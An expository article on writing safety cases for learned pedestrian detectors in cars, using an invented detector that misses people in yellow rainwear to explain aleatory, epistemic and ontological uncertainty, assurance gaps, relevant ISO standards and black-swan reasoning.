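# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in safety cases for learned perception: stating doubt about rare failures

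## What a safety case for a learned vision component has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Industries such as nuclear power, rail and aviation have long used safety cases to justify putting systems into service. Engineers now write them for cars that recognise their surroundings with a trained neural network. It is particularly hard to establish how far to trust the network in rare situations that appeared in neither its training data nor its tests. Some of the doubt about these situations is aleatory, meaning that it comes from variation that a model treats as random and that more data will not remove. Some is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or analysis could reduce. Some concerns things missing from the model altogether.

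### Claims, evidence and assumptions

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The argument consists of claims, which are statements that are either true or false. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) adopts a stricter definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under which a claim limits both the value of a well-defined property and the uncertainty about that value. "The detector finds nearly all pedestrians" would not qualify. "The detector reports at least 99.99% of pedestrians in time for the car to brake" comes closer if the developer also states how certain that figure is.

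Evidence is whatever supports a claim, such as test results, design analyses or records of how people labelled the training images. Assumptions are conditions the argument takes as given, for instance that the windscreen in front of the camera is clean. The argument holds only where its assumptions hold, as *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper describes AMLAS, a method for building safety cases around trained components.

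The developer writes the safety case, and an assessor inside or outside the company judges it. That judgement often informs the decision whether to release the system. Critics cited in *Safety cases for frontier AI* say that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and to review.

### An invented pedestrian detector

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians. A camera films the road, a neural network (the detector) marks the pedestrians in each frame, and the car brakes if one of them is in its path. The developer runs the detector on recordings of 10,000 pedestrian encounters, looking for dangerous misses, where the detector reports a person too late for the brakes to prevent a collision, and finds none. An assessor reviewing the recordings then notices that none of the 10,000 pedestrians wore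 yellow rainwear.

The test contains no direct information about how the detector handles such a person. It may do well, because a bright coat stands out against a grey street, or it may have learned to treat large yellow patches as road signs or construction barriers. Somebody still has to decide whether the car can go on sale and what the safety case should state about the coat.

Published safety cases for comparable systems exist. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents one for an emergency braking system in which radar signals an imminent collision and a neural network decides whether the object ahead is a pedestrian. A further check rejects images unlike those the network was trained on. The developers made a complete case feasible by assuming ideal conditions that a car on public roads would not have, with a top speed of 70 km/h and no surrounding traffic.

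### Training data in place of a specification

For conventional software, engineers write down what the program should do, and testers check it against that document. Nobody can do this for a pedestrian detector, because a single high-definition frame holds more than six million pixel values and no one knows how to write rules that identify every arrangement of them that shows a person. Developers instead collect images, have people mark the pedestrians, and adjust the network until its output matches the marks. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists this use of training data "in place of a detailed specification" among the specific difficulties of assuring such systems. If the data include no pedestrians in yellow rainwear, this substitute for a specification does not cover them.

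A learned vision component still has written requirements, but they cover only part of what people want from it. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or how hidden a pedestrian can be before the detector is allowed to miss them, or how many wrong frames in a row the car can tolerate. Burton asks for all of these to be settled. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. They want the specification to include features that may affect detection, such as lighting, occlusion and variations in clothing. An assessor who asks about raincoats can cite this advice, but it gives only the general category of clothing, so someone still has to think of specific cases such as raincoats.

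The semantic gap is safety engineers' term for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. Burton and Herd write that, for a network that recognises pedestrians, an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian creates uncertainty that may be severe. One of their remedies is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. The requirement would then cover a figure in a yellow cape whether or not it counts as a person, though the system would still have to detect it.

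The numbers in the requirements need a derivation as well. Paterson and colleagues work through one for stop signs:

1. Decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Estimate how many signs the car will meet in that distance, which turns the figure into a permissible probability of missing any single sign.
3. Allow for the camera delivering many frames of each sign, so that the detector has many chances, and work out how many of them must succeed.
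4. Use the car's top speed and its worst-case braking to fix the distance at which detection has to happen.

They conclude that the detector must locate the sign correctly in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. They then translate this and two companion requirements into a score that developers can compute on labelled images, and require the score to hold across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscuration and damage to the sign. Each step adds an assumption about traffic, braking or weather. A pedestrian detector needs the same kind of derivation, and its assessor has to check each assumption, because an overly generous one early on makes every later figure less strict.

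### Where the system works, and what can defeat it

The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work. Suppose the invented car's domain includes town streets in the rain. People in yellow rainwear are then part of the domain, so the safety case has to cover them even though the tests did not. A developer can list rain, fog and darkness and still leave out what people wear when it rains. Paterson and colleagues treat the completeness of such descriptions as ongoing research.

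A detector can miss the yellow coat without being broken. The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as built but the system's specification or performance falls short, which engineers call a functional insufficiency. The standard identifies machine learning as an area where this problem is especially relevant. Its scope includes emergency intervention systems, so it applies to automatic braking.

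An insufficiency can have no effect for years until it meets a triggering condition, which is a circumstance in the environment that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The weakness does no harm on a straight road, but when the road curves and a slower vehicle is ahead, the radar detects that vehicle late. Nobody has shown that yellow rainwear has any such effect on the invented detector, so it is a "potential triggering condition", ISO's term for a circumstance whose effect is not yet established, according to the definition reproduced in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023).

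ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios relevant to a system's use by whether the developer knows of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The division might look like this for the invented car.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult in a dark coat crosses in daylight, and tests show timely detection | A child steps out from behind a parked van, and the developer knows that detection comes late |
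| Unknown | Someone crosses carrying a surfboard; nobody considered the case, but the detector would cope | Someone crosses in clothing that nobody considered, and the detector would miss them |

Yellow rainwear was in the bottom row until the assessor noticed it. It is now a known possibility, but no one can yet say which column it belongs in. A safety case needs room for such entries, which is one reason a list of passed tests is not enough.

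Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) write in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They also stress that the size of each area in the standard's diagram represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, which depends on how often a scenario occurs and how bad the harm would be. ISO also requires developers to consider the statistical dependence between a triggering condition and the scenario in which it does damage. For example, people wear yellow rainwear mostly when it rains, which is also when the camera performs worst and the car takes longest to stop.

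*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that ISO 21448 suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. The developer therefore has to supply a way to measure how large the unknown hazardous area is.

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends both older standards to trained components. It adds a model of how functional insufficiencies arise, guidance on the life cycle of data sets, and clauses on evaluating the safety argument and re-evaluating it while the cars are in use. It concentrates on principles for an argument that each project builds for itself and leaves out detailed product requirements, on the grounds that applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast.

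*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the component. The paper argues that no such breakdown is available for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. An assessor should therefore ask where the detector's target came from before asking whether the detector meets it. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, so neither standard is in its final form.

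### The acceptance condition and the assurance gap

What would it mean for the detector to be acceptably safe? Burton and Herd answer with a condition on probabilities, which Burton had earlier written out as

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

Here *I* is the set of possible inputs *i*. *A(i)* means that the input satisfies the assumptions, including those about the operational design domain. *M(i)* is the output for that input, and *G(i, M(i))* means that the output meets its guarantee, for instance that the detector reports the pedestrian in time. *P(i)* is the probability that the input occurs in operation, and *AC* is the acceptance criterion. Among inputs that occur in operation and satisfy the assumptions, the output must meet its guarantee with probability at least *AC*.

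The formula requires a decision about what counts as an input. A detector that fails on 5% of frames may still report every pedestrian in time, so a criterion for frames differs from a criterion for encounters. For the invented detector, an input is a whole encounter.

Inputs outside the assumptions drop out of both sums. For example, the developer could exclude rain from the operational design domain, which would also exclude most yellow raincoats. This is legitimate only if something keeps the system from operating in the rain, so Burton calls for separate arguments that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation.

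The condition is also an average, so it can hide consistent failure on one group. Suppose that people in yellow rainwear make up one in 20,000 encounters on the road, and that the detector misses every one of them but nobody else. It then succeeds in 99.995% of encounters and satisfies a criterion of 99.99%, even though it never detects a recognisable group of people. Burton allows for guarantees that restrict how errors may be distributed, for example equally across classes of input. An assessor who finds these misses unacceptable has to insist on such a guarantee.

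The greatest difficulty is *P(i)*, because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of encounter occurs. Developers therefore use an estimated failure rate, the number of failures in the test set divided by the number of tests. This treats all inputs as equally likely, which they rarely are. Suppose another detector misses 1% of pedestrians at night and none by day. If 10% of its test encounters happened at night, the estimated failure rate is 0.1%. But if 30% of real encounters happen at night, the actual rate is 0.3%, even though every individual test result was correct.

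This creates what Burton and Herd call an assurance gap, an unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation. In the raincoat example, the estimated rate is zero and the actual rate is one in 20,000. A representative sample of 10,000 encounters would more often than not contain no yellow rainwear. Whether the gap matters depends on the criterion. The detector meets a criterion of 99.99% but not one of 99.999%, even though it had no failures in testing.

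Sampling is only one source of the gap. Developers often cannot measure directly whether the output meets its guarantee, so they infer this from measured properties that they believe go along with it, such as robustness to sensor noise. If that belief is wrong, more tests of the same properties will not close the gap. Burton and Herd conclude that a case needs both statistical evidence and qualitative reasons for accepting the assumptions behind the statistics. That seems right for the invented detector. Its test record can support a number, but that number applies to the road only if the recordings resemble conditions there, which the record alone cannot establish.

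### Doubt in the detector and doubt in the assessor

In these arguments, "uncertainty" has two meanings that are easily confused. Predictive uncertainty is the component's uncertainty about its output for one input. At dusk, for example, the detector might give a shape at the kerb a score of 0.55 for "pedestrian". Such scores are useful if they match reality. In Burton's example, about 80% of all objects that a network reports with a score of 0.8 should be correct detections. Burton and Herd warn that scores often do not match reality, because the conditions under which learning theory would guarantee good predictions often do not hold in practice.

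Assurance uncertainty is the assessor's uncertainty about whether the safety argument and its evidence hold. For example, an assessor may wonder whether 10,000 encounters without a yellow raincoat are enough evidence of how the component will perform on a wet November street. Czarnecki and Salay make much the same distinction between a perception system's limited knowledge of the scene and people's uncertainty about whether the vehicle will behave safely enough.

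Low uncertainty in a detector's score is no evidence of low uncertainty about the detector's reliability. The detector could give a person in yellow rainwear a score of 0.02 for "pedestrian", which means near certainty that nobody is there, and be wrong. An assessor reassured by that score would be treating the network's confidence as evidence of how well it detects people in yellow rainwear. Recording a few hundred encounters with such people and using them only for testing would reduce the assessor's doubt about the detector's performance on them, whatever the results, but would not change the detector's scores.

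## Deciding whether a doubt is aleatory, epistemic or outside the model

Sorting doubts before asking for evidence helps an assessor avoid spending resources on evidence that leaves the doubt in place. Test recordings of people in yellow rainwear could reduce epistemic doubt about whether the system detects them. The recordings would not resolve aleatory doubt about which pedestrian will step off the kerb tomorrow, and they would do little to address the doubt outside the model, that the developer has overlooked something other than clothing.

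### Two planets and an unexpected third

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) defines three kinds of uncertainty in relation to a model, meaning a simplified representation that people use to draw conclusions about a real system. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness of a process as the model represents it, and more data doesn't reduce it while the model stays the same. Epistemic uncertainty is what people know they don't know about the model or about how accurately it represents the system. Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system, which is therefore missing from the model.

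Their illustration is a universe that contains only two planets. One modeller applies Newton's laws, which give every future position once the starting positions and speeds are known, so this model contains no randomness. Another ignores the laws, repeatedly records the planets' positions, and estimates the probability of finding a planet in any given region. In this second model, the uncertainty about a planet's location at a particular moment is aleatory, although the planets are the same.

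Both models also contain epistemic uncertainty. Newton's equations in their simplest form treat each planet as a point, but a real planet has an uneven surface and interior, so the predictions are slightly off until somebody measures how the mass is distributed and includes it. The other model estimates its probabilities from a limited number of observations, and more observations bring them closer to the true values. Then the planets start to move in a way that contradicts both models, because there is a third planet. More precise data on the mass of the first two would not have helped, since neither model allowed for another body.

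*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and as aleatory if the modeller sees none. The division therefore depends on the model and on the person using it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance. Somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so for that person the uncertainty would be epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the more general point that a richer model that tracks additional variables can explain some of what a simpler model treats as noise.

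Safety case writers who call a detector's misses random should also state which conditions their model distinguishes. If they write that the misses are random in a model that distinguishes only day from night, an assessor can check the claim, for example by asking whether distance or the brightness of clothing would explain some of the misses.

The two kinds of uncertainty also occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* uses wind loads on a building as its example. The wind varies at random, but engineers estimate the statistics of that variation from past records, so they have epistemic uncertainty about an aleatory quantity. The same is true of a detector's miss rate.

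### A sorting procedure

The definitions can serve as a procedure for one doubt at a time.

1. Write down the model. List the circumstances and the categories of object that it distinguishes, and what it leaves to chance.
2. Check whether the model can express the doubt at all. If it has no variable or category for the thing in question, the uncertainty is ontological, and somebody has to extend the model before data can help.
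3. Ask whether more data of the same sort would shrink the doubt. If so, it is epistemic, and the developer can simply carry on collecting.
4. If not, ask whether data from elsewhere would, such as staged recordings or another city. If so, the doubt is still epistemic, but the developer has to change how it collects data.
5. Treat whatever is left as aleatory relative to this model. Record it as a rate, and consider whether a finer model or a different sensor would be worth the effort.

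Suppose the invented developer describes each encounter by time of day, weather, distance and how much of the person is hidden. The description has no entry for clothing, so at step 2 the doubt about yellow rainwear is classed as outside the model. Once the assessor has insisted on adding clothing, the doubt moves to step 3. More drives on the same mostly dry routes would add few yellow coats or none, but staged recordings could reduce the doubt, so step 4 classes it as epistemic. If 400 of these recordings show that the detector misses about 1 in 100 people in yellow rainwear, for no reason that anyone can find, the remaining variation is aleatory in the extended model. Because the class of a doubt can change as people learn more, a safety case should record when each classification was made.

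Steps 3 and 4 need to be separate because machine learning usually defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data will remove, which combines the two steps. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty. The proof uses an artificial case that adapts easily to the detector. In the adapted case, every recording shows people in ordinary clothes. A hidden fact, equally likely to be true or false, determines whether the detector works on yellow coats but doesn't affect its results for ordinary clothes. The doubt about yellow coats then stays at one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, however many ordinary encounters the developer records. A single encounter with a yellow coat removes it. Young calls such doubt "mechanism-reducible" and calls doubt that shrinks with more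 of the same data "sample-reducible".

A second version of the case allows for noise. Suppose the detector reports either 90% of people in yellow coats or only 10%, again with even odds. Young measures the epistemic part of the doubt by how much the hidden fact would tell us about the next result, which here starts at 0.37 in natural-logarithm units. After *k* recordings of people in yellow coats, the average remaining doubt is at most

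$$\left(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^{k}$$

where *ε* is the smaller of the two rates, here 0.1. The expression in brackets comes to 0.6, so ten staged recordings reduce the doubt to 0.006 or less, under 2% of where it started. Ordinary recordings leave it at 0.37 in any number. A real detector could succeed at any rate between the two, so ten recordings would settle less in practice, but the contrast between the two sources of data would remain.

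Ordinary driving does occasionally include yellow rainwear. Young shows that *n* random samples do almost nothing to reduce doubt unless at least about one in *n* of them is a relevant case. If one encounter in 20,000 involves yellow rainwear, at least a quarter of the original doubt remains on average after 10,000 random encounters.

### Whether ontological uncertainty is a separate kind

Some authors use only two kinds of uncertainty, aleatory and epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen count refining the model among the ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty, and adding a missing category is arguably a refinement. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* also treats ignorance about a model's domain of validity as epistemic. On this view, the third planet was a large epistemic problem from the start.

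Gansch and Adee separate ontological uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty because it needs different remedies. Further observation reduces epistemic uncertainty about the categories a model already has, but a missing category requires studying the environment more thoroughly and extending the model. They admit that the boundary is blurred and suggest a rule of thumb that doubt about a model's accuracy is epistemic, while doubt about its correctness is ontological. Another sign is how surprised people are when they observe the new behaviour.

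Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, distinguishes changing a model's parameters from changing the model altogether. One of his examples is the e-scooter, which was not part of road traffic a decade earlier. Modelling cars and cyclists more precisely would not have added the missing category. Another is a Volvo system for detecting large animals that failed on kangaroos because of how they move. Adee classes this failure as a black swan, but it also shows that the boundary between the two kinds of change is blurred. The system had a category for large animals, and kangaroos were known to live in Australia, so the failure can be described either as a poor model of large animals or as the absence of a category for hopping ones.

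Fauriat (2026) gives a stronger reason for the separation in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, an article whose author declares that a language model generated the prose. A confidence interval reflects only what the model includes, so things outside the model do not make it wider. For the invented detector, an interval calculated from 10,000 encounters without a miss has the same width whether or not anybody has thought of yellow rainwear. Ordinary epistemic uncertainty does affect the width, and an interval calculated from 100 encounters would be visibly wider. An assessor can therefore see a shortage of data in the results, but not a missing category. Fauriat concludes that no formal method working inside a model can establish that the model is adequate, and recommends adversarial review, exploration and exercises in which people imagine that the system has failed and look for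 the reasons.

Others doubt that the vocabulary is worth keeping. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have given the two terms too many meanings, and proposes starting instead from the decision to be made and the losses a mistake would cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty "not crucial", because engineers can express both as probabilities and combine them in one risk estimate. It grants that the distinction helps people understand complex systems when data are limited.

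A single estimate may be enough to compare the average risk with a target, but it doesn't show how the harm would occur. Suppose 100 people in yellow rainwear cross in front of cars with this detector. If each has an independent 1% chance of going unreported, the average is one miss. If there is a 1% chance that the detector misses everyone dressed this way, the average is also one miss, but the outcome is either none or 100. A few staged recordings before the car goes on sale would reveal the second problem but provide little evidence about the first, so the distinction matters when deciding what to test. The label "ontological uncertainty" is likewise useful as long as it leads people to look for missing categories, and it stops applying to a category once they have found it.

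### A network with a place for unknown objects

Gansch and Adee also show how a calculation can include things its designers did not anticipate. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which conditional probabilities link uncertain quantities. It has two parts, the real object and the output of a camera with a trained classifier. The designers expected only cars and pedestrians, but the network also allows for an unknown object. The real object is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 and something unknown with probability 0.1. Gansch and Adee treat the spread over these three possibilities as aleatory, and the "unknown" state represents ontological uncertainty.

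| Classifier's answer | If the object is a car | If it is a pedestrian | If it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0 |
| "Pedestrian" | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Car or pedestrian, undetermined | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| "None" | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.7 |

The "car or pedestrian" row holds probability that the analyst cannot yet divide between the two answers. The classifier never gives this combined answer, so the row represents epistemic uncertainty about the classifier's performance. The classifier's chance of answering "pedestrian" when a pedestrian is there is therefore between 0.9 and 0.95, and more test data would narrow the range.

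The column for unknown objects adds up to only 0.9, while the other two add up to 1. Gansch and Adee do not explain the missing 0.1, which is probably a slip. With the numbers as printed, the probability that the object is unknown when the answer is "none" is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.045 + 0.3 \times 0.045 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.07}{0.1105} \approx 63\%$$

An unknown object is therefore the most likely explanation for the answer "none", even though only a tenth of all objects are unknown. The calculation assumes that some object is present, because the network has no state for an empty road.

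If unknown objects instead have a probability of 0.2, and the other two are scaled down in proportion to 0.533 and 0.267, the result rises to 0.14/0.176, or about 80%. With a probability of 0.01 for unknown objects, it is about 14%. The missing 0.1 matters much less. Putting it under "none" changes the earlier result to 66% and the 80% to 82%, while putting it in the undetermined row changes neither. The answer depends mostly on how common unknown objects are, which by definition nobody has been able to count. Adee holds that ontological uncertainty would become epistemic if an algorithm could quantify it, so the probability of unknown objects has to be an expert's guess. An assessor reviewing such a network should ask for the results under several guesses.

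This network would treat a person in yellow rainwear like any other pedestrian, with at least a 90% chance of a correct answer. It can represent unfamiliar objects but not unfamiliar versions of familiar ones. To express the assessor's doubt, someone would have to split the pedestrian column by clothing, and nobody has data for the new column yet.

### Levels and severity

The three kinds do not rank doubts by how serious they are. Burton and Herd use two scales from other fields to grade doubts about a safety argument. One is the economist Sheila Dow's hierarchy, whose first four levels run from chance variation to ignorance of how a system works.

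| Level | What is uncertain | For the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome of a random process, measured by its variance | Whether the next encounter ends in a miss, given a known miss rate |
| 2 | A claim, given the evidence, often expressed as a confidence interval | How far the true miss rate may lie above the zero in the test |
| 3 | Whether the relevant evidence is complete | Whether recordings without yellow rainwear are enough to judge people who wear it |
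| 4 | Whether anyone knows the structure of the system and its surroundings | Whether the list of circumstances that affect detection leaves something out |

The other scale, by Bradley and Drechsler, measures severity by how much information a person has for a judgement. Certainty means knowing everything relevant. Mild uncertainty allows a precise judgement, such as a probability. Severe uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise judgement, and ignorance allows none. The scales are independent, so a doubt at level 2 can be mild or severe depending on the width of the interval. As a doubt becomes more severe, it starts to become one at the next level up.

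At levels 1 and 2 an assessor can work with statistics. At level 3 the assessor needs subjective probabilities or similar methods, and at level 4 Burton and Herd expect mostly qualitative judgement. They equate severe uncertainty or ignorance at level 4 with ontological uncertainty, which only an outsider with other knowledge of the system and its environment can resolve. The assessor who noticed the missing rainwear did this for the invented developer.

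Burton and Herd apply the scales to a pedestrian detector with an added check that rejects unfamiliar images. A developer can measure how often the check works on a prepared set of images. But confidence in the result remains limited at levels 3 and 4 because nobody can define "unfamiliar" precisely and truly unfamiliar images are rare. Burton and Herd recommend dedicated tests, including some with artificial or altered images.

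Burton and Herd count a safety argument as high-confidence if its assertions involve only mild uncertainty at each of the four levels. The invented detector would not qualify. Its test record leaves mild uncertainty at level 2, but the doubt about yellow rainwear is severe at level 3, and nobody has yet shown that clothing was the only omission. The standard is demanding for any car on public roads, so they propose acknowledging the remaining uncertainty and restricting the conditions in which the system operates until the argument is strong enough.

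### How people misfile a doubt

Suppose the developer extends the test to 40,000 encounters and the detector misses two people. The recordings are labelled by time of day, weather and distance, and the two misses have none of these in common. The developer therefore reports the misses as random, at a rate of one in 20,000, which is within the target. Both people wore yellow capes, but nobody notices because the labels don't cover clothing.

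The safety case now treats a missing category as noise. Since people don't expect noise to have a cause, the developer does not record more people in capes or retrain the detector, and the next person in a cape faces a far higher risk than the overall miss rate. The mistake also makes other calculations wrong. If a detector misses 5% of frames independently and at random, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about one in ten trillion, but if a yellow cape causes the misses, the detector may well miss all ten. An assessor can guard against this by having someone watch the recording of every miss before anyone classes it as random.

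The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty leads to a related error. A developer who keeps adding ordinary recordings without reducing the doubt about yellow rainwear may conclude that the doubt is irreducible and therefore aleatory. Young's artificial case shows why that does not follow. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes a similar disagreement about errors that remain because the chosen type of model cannot represent the right answer. Some researchers call these errors aleatory because even unlimited data would not remove them, while others object that a better type of model would. The second view is preferable for a safety case because it keeps a possible remedy on record.

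A detector's own uncertainty estimates may not be enough to classify a doubt. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) covers networks that estimate both kinds of uncertainty for each input. An object absent from the training data should produce high epistemic uncertainty, and a camera image from a night drive should produce high aleatory uncertainty. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Young proves that under some training conditions this disagreement falls to zero while the actual doubt remains, and that under others it reflects the random numbers used to start training. The conditions are idealised, but the results are reason enough not to close a doubt just because several networks agree.

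People also misclassify doubts as epistemic when they are outside the model. If the developer has overlooked a category of clothing or vehicle, another 10,000 encounters on the same routes will probably not reveal it. Gansch and Adee recommend studying the environment more broadly and observing the cars after release. They expect redundant sensors and similar safeguards to help little here, because designers can build in only what they know. They generally prefer to prevent uncertainty, for example by narrowing the operational design domain.

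More data can also be the wrong remedy for variation that is aleatory in the current model. If the camera collects too little light on an unlit road, more night recordings will improve the estimate of how often the detector fails there. To make the detector fail less often, the developer would have to improve the camera, strengthen the headlights, add a second sensor such as radar, or limit the car's speed at night.

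## Judging whether a feared failure is a black swan

An assessor who asks about yellow rainwear may be told that nobody can foresee everything. Engineers and journalists often call an unforeseen failure a black swan. It matters whether the term fits, because it implies who could have found the failure and how hard they would have had to look.

### Taleb's criteria

Taleb (2007), who popularized the term "black swan", recalls in *Prologue to The Black Swan* that people in the Old World were sure all swans were white until they reached Australia. One black bird refuted a belief that millions of sightings had supported. Similarly, the detector's 10,000 encounters without a dangerous miss support the claim that it never has one, but a single dangerous miss would refute it.

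The prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, gives a Black Swan three attributes. Nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable. A collision with someone in yellow rainwear would easily have the third attribute, since investigators could explain that the network had learned to treat large yellow patches as signs. The impact would be extreme for the victim, although Taleb's examples are on the scale of the First World War and the 1987 stock market crash.

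The collision would not meet the condition about the past. Koopman (2026), in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, reports his team's finding that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers apparently had not trained it in rain or in construction zones. Anyone who knew of this result had a convincing reason to expect the same failure elsewhere.

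The developer of the invented detector may not have known of the failure, which matters because Taleb holds that a Black Swan depends on the observer. He considers looking for an "objective Black Swan", one that would be a Black Swan for every observer, the most severe misreading of his idea. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) similarly notes that a few people thought the 1987 stock market crash was possible, while most had no idea of it.

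*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) instead uses "black swan" to mean an event that a neural network "was never trained to understand". In that sense, yellow rainwear could be a black swan for the detector even if the company's engineers had worried about it for years. A safety case should avoid this usage, because it confuses a gap in the network's training with a gap in the assessor's knowledge.

### Aven's three kinds of surprise

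Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, adapted the idea for risk analysis. His *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. He distinguishes three kinds. *Black Swans* (2017), a Norwegian Oil and Gas Association report to which he contributed, illustrates them partly with a container of drinking water that turns out to hold poison.

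| Who knew of the event | The association's example | For the invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A new type of virus | A weakness that no one in any field has recognised, so no example is possible |
| Other people, but not the analysts | A poisonous liquid that other specialists know of and the analysts overlook | Yellow rainwear, if the developer has never heard of Koopman's result |
| The analysts, who judged its probability negligible | A poisonous liquid that the analysts considered and excluded on physical grounds | Yellow rainwear, if the developer considered it and decided that bright clothing must be easy to see |

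The same collision can therefore belong in different rows depending on what the developer knew and when. The assessor also has different work to do for each row.

Events unknown to everyone call for an open-ended search. The association considers them fairly unlikely in the petroleum industry, where knowledge is strong and experience extensive. It would be hard to say the same of learned perception. Even a mature field can be wrong. Until around 1960, experts believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported them but had used too little gas, and later trials with more gas produced explosions. A test programme can seem to confirm a false belief for years if every test leaves out the same condition.

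For a detector, an open-ended search means trying conditions that nobody has a particular reason to suspect. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) argues that people cannot write a comprehensive set of concrete edge-case scenarios by hand because the parameters have too many possible combinations. Ordinary random sampling also works poorly with so many parameters and does not target edge cases. The paper proposes generating scenarios automatically, but somebody still has to look for parameters that the generator leaves out, such as clothing.

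Developers need outside expertise to learn about events that other people already know about. The developer could have learned about yellow clothing by reading or by asking engineers who had tested other detectors. Some useful knowledge is about local habits. Koopman mentions families who walk to worship on Friday evenings and students who run across a busy road from their buses just before class. A school crossing guard may know more about such habits than anyone in the company, so the assessor should ask whom the developer consulted.

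Events that the analysts dismissed call for a second look at the probability. In slides on risk assessment, Aven recommends listing the assumptions behind a low probability, assessing the risk that each one is wrong, and trying to reduce the largest of these risks. Suppose the developer puts the chance of missing a person in yellow rainwear at 0.0001, on the assumption that the colour of clothing makes no difference. The assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that this assumption is wrong, in which case the detector would miss half of these people. The overall probability of a miss is then

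$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.5 \approx 0.025$$

This is about 250 times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is wrong. Improving the estimate of 0.0001 would waste effort, while a few staged recordings could test the assumption directly.

The number of cars also matters. The association points out that an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one oil installation has a probability of about 1 in 100 across a hundred of them. If a car has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a certain failure, a fleet of 500,000 independent cars has a 39% chance of at least one such failure that year. If the failure happens, it should not surprise a developer who dismissed it because of the figure for one car.

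Not all rare events are black swans, even in Aven's broad sense. The association contrasts black swans with "perfect storms", rare combinations of well-understood conditions whose frequency experts can calculate accurately. A child running out from behind a van at dusk in heavy rain could be a perfect storm if the developer had reliable figures for how often this happens and how the detector performs. Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, uses black swans to represent epistemic uncertainty and perfect storms to represent aleatory uncertainty.

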